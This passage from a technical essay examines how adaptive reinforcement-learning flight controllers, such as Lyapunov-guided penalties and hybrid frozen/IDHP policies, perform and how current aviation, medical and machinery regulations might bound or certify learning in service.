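The penalty in Li and van Kampen's controller targets behaviour directly. They use the actuator's maximum speed to derive a limit on how much the command may change in one step. The penalty grows when changes exceed this limit and can decrease when they stay below it. In simulation, this made the commands smoother and improved tracking. But a penalty only discourages violations, so some can still occur while the controller learns. A rate limiter after the network would prevent them, though the network would then be learning from commands that the aircraft never received.

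*Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* uses a penalty for a more ambitious purpose. Starting from the requirement that a Lyapunov function V must fall with every step, the paper derives a condition that allows for errors in the incremental model:

upper limit on V(next state) < V(present state) − allowance

It then adds the condition to the actor's loss as a term with a hand-set weight. The current value of V and the allowance don't depend on the actor's weights, so they drop out, leaving a penalty on the predicted V of the next state. The penalty pushes the actor to make V small, but the program never checks whether V has fallen.

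The simulated vehicle followed a wave in angle of attack. With the penalty, the angle-of-attack error shrank slightly faster between 5 and 10 seconds. A second penalty, on the part that controls pitch rate, made that error smaller and smoother between 20 and 40 seconds. V, the critic's own output, rose early in learning, so the condition did not hold then. The paper also shows that zero error isn't an equilibrium while the command is moving, so the error can grow again after reaching zero. The method therefore improves behaviour a little but does not bound the parameters, the tracking error or the behaviour itself. A certificate like the docking spacecraft's is much stronger, because a verifier checks its condition in every state of the region.

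### Adding learning to a tested policy

Another approach is to train a controller in simulation, freeze it, and let only an added part learn in flight. Teirlinck and van Kampen (2024), in *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the simulated Citation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons using soft actor-critic, the method of Dally and van Kampen. Then they froze it and inserted a new layer after each hidden layer. Each new layer started as an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, so the combined controller at first behaved exactly like the frozen one. IDHP then adjusted the new layers in flight.

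After a minute of online training, they compared the two controllers on flights with climbs, descents and turns. The table shows the average tracking error as a percentage of the range of the commands:

| Condition | Frozen policy | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 2.77% | 2.03% |
| Elevator 70% less effective | 7.99% | 2.53% |
| Ailerons 90% less effective | 3.28% | 2.46% |

Learning made a large difference only for the weakened elevator. With the weakened ailerons, the frozen policy performed almost as well as the learning one by increasing their deflection from about 4 degrees to 26. So a good frozen controller can handle some severe faults. Learning also made the aircraft oscillate more, mainly in pitch, and sensor noise made this worse.

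The online training was not reliable either. Teirlinck and van Kampen repeated it 50 times for each of three spreads of the critic's random starting weights. They counted a run as successful if the weights converged and the commands were smooth enough. The success rate was 100% with the narrowest spread, 72% with the middle one, which they used for their main results, and 48% with the widest. The narrowest spread is clearly the best choice, but by the rule of three, 50 successes in 50 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

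They suggest that a controller whose learning fails could safely return to the frozen policy in flight. This is the design's most attractive feature, because resetting the new layers to the identity restores exactly the controller that engineers have tested. Like run-time assurance, this fallback needs a monitor that detects the failure in time. It would also need a smooth transition, since a sudden reset could make the elevator jump.

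However, the two new layers that learn online have 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192 adjustable weights, more than the roughly 5,000 parameters of the frozen network, so calling the online part "limited" would be misleading. The design restricts which weights may change but not by how much, and it sets no bound on tracking error or behaviour.

Projection could supply the missing bound. If an operator kept the first new layer within a distance of 0.1 of the identity matrix, that layer could change its input by at most 10% of the input's size. With a similar limit on the second layer, engineers could calculate how far the elevator command might depart from that of the tested policy, and any proof with enough margin would remain valid throughout the flight. Teirlinck and van Kampen did not try this. An elevator that has lost 70% of its effect must move 3.3 times as far to do the same job, so a limit tight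 enough to preserve the proofs may be too tight to let the controller compensate for such a fault.

Engineers could instead use learning only in emergencies. Crespo, Matsutani and Annaswamy describe an architecture in which a fixed controller provides good performance in normal flight and an adaptive one provides robustness in abnormal conditions. This helps a certifier because the evidence about the fixed controller holds for nearly all flights. The adaptive controller then needs to be better than a fixed one in a damaged aircraft, which is an easier standard to meet than safety on every flight. But a false alarm could activate the adaptive controller in a healthy aircraft, so the standard can't be too low.

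### What do the rules allow?

Jacklin wrote in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008) that gain scheduling was in use but that no controller with a learning algorithm had reached commercial aircraft, and gave the certification process as the reason. Civil certification assumes that engineers specify and verify a system's behaviour before it enters service. A controller that changes in service doesn't fit that assumption, and the new rules for AI do not yet provide for it.

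The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI from learning AI and sets no objectives for learning AI. IDHP counts as learning AI when used as its designers intended.

In Europe, Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval. Developers may retrain a model on the ground, but the new version needs its own evidence. Proposed Issue 03 extends the paper to reinforcement learning, but the extension concerns how developers train a controller, not whether it may keep learning in service.

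Medical regulation in the United States has gone further. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, allows changes that happen automatically and differ from one device to the next.

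A plan for a flight controller might specify which gains may change, by how much, and which tests each new set must pass. That could work well for updates between flights, when there is time to calculate margins and run simulations. It works poorly for IDHP, which can change its weights at every time step, because nobody can test each new set in the few milliseconds before it moves the elevator. The regulator would have to approve the learning rule itself, which again requires a bound on what that rule can do.

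The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, sets such a bound in general terms. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", such as factory robots that continue to learn, but not aircraft themselves. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable ways the behaviour may develop after sale. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. If a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it.

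This is the clearest example of a bound on behaviour among the limits discussed here, since it restricts what the machine does but leaves the weights free to change. It is practical for a robot arm because a fence or a separate switch can keep the arm within its movement space, and stopping is usually safe. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and it can recover from fewer states when something breaks.
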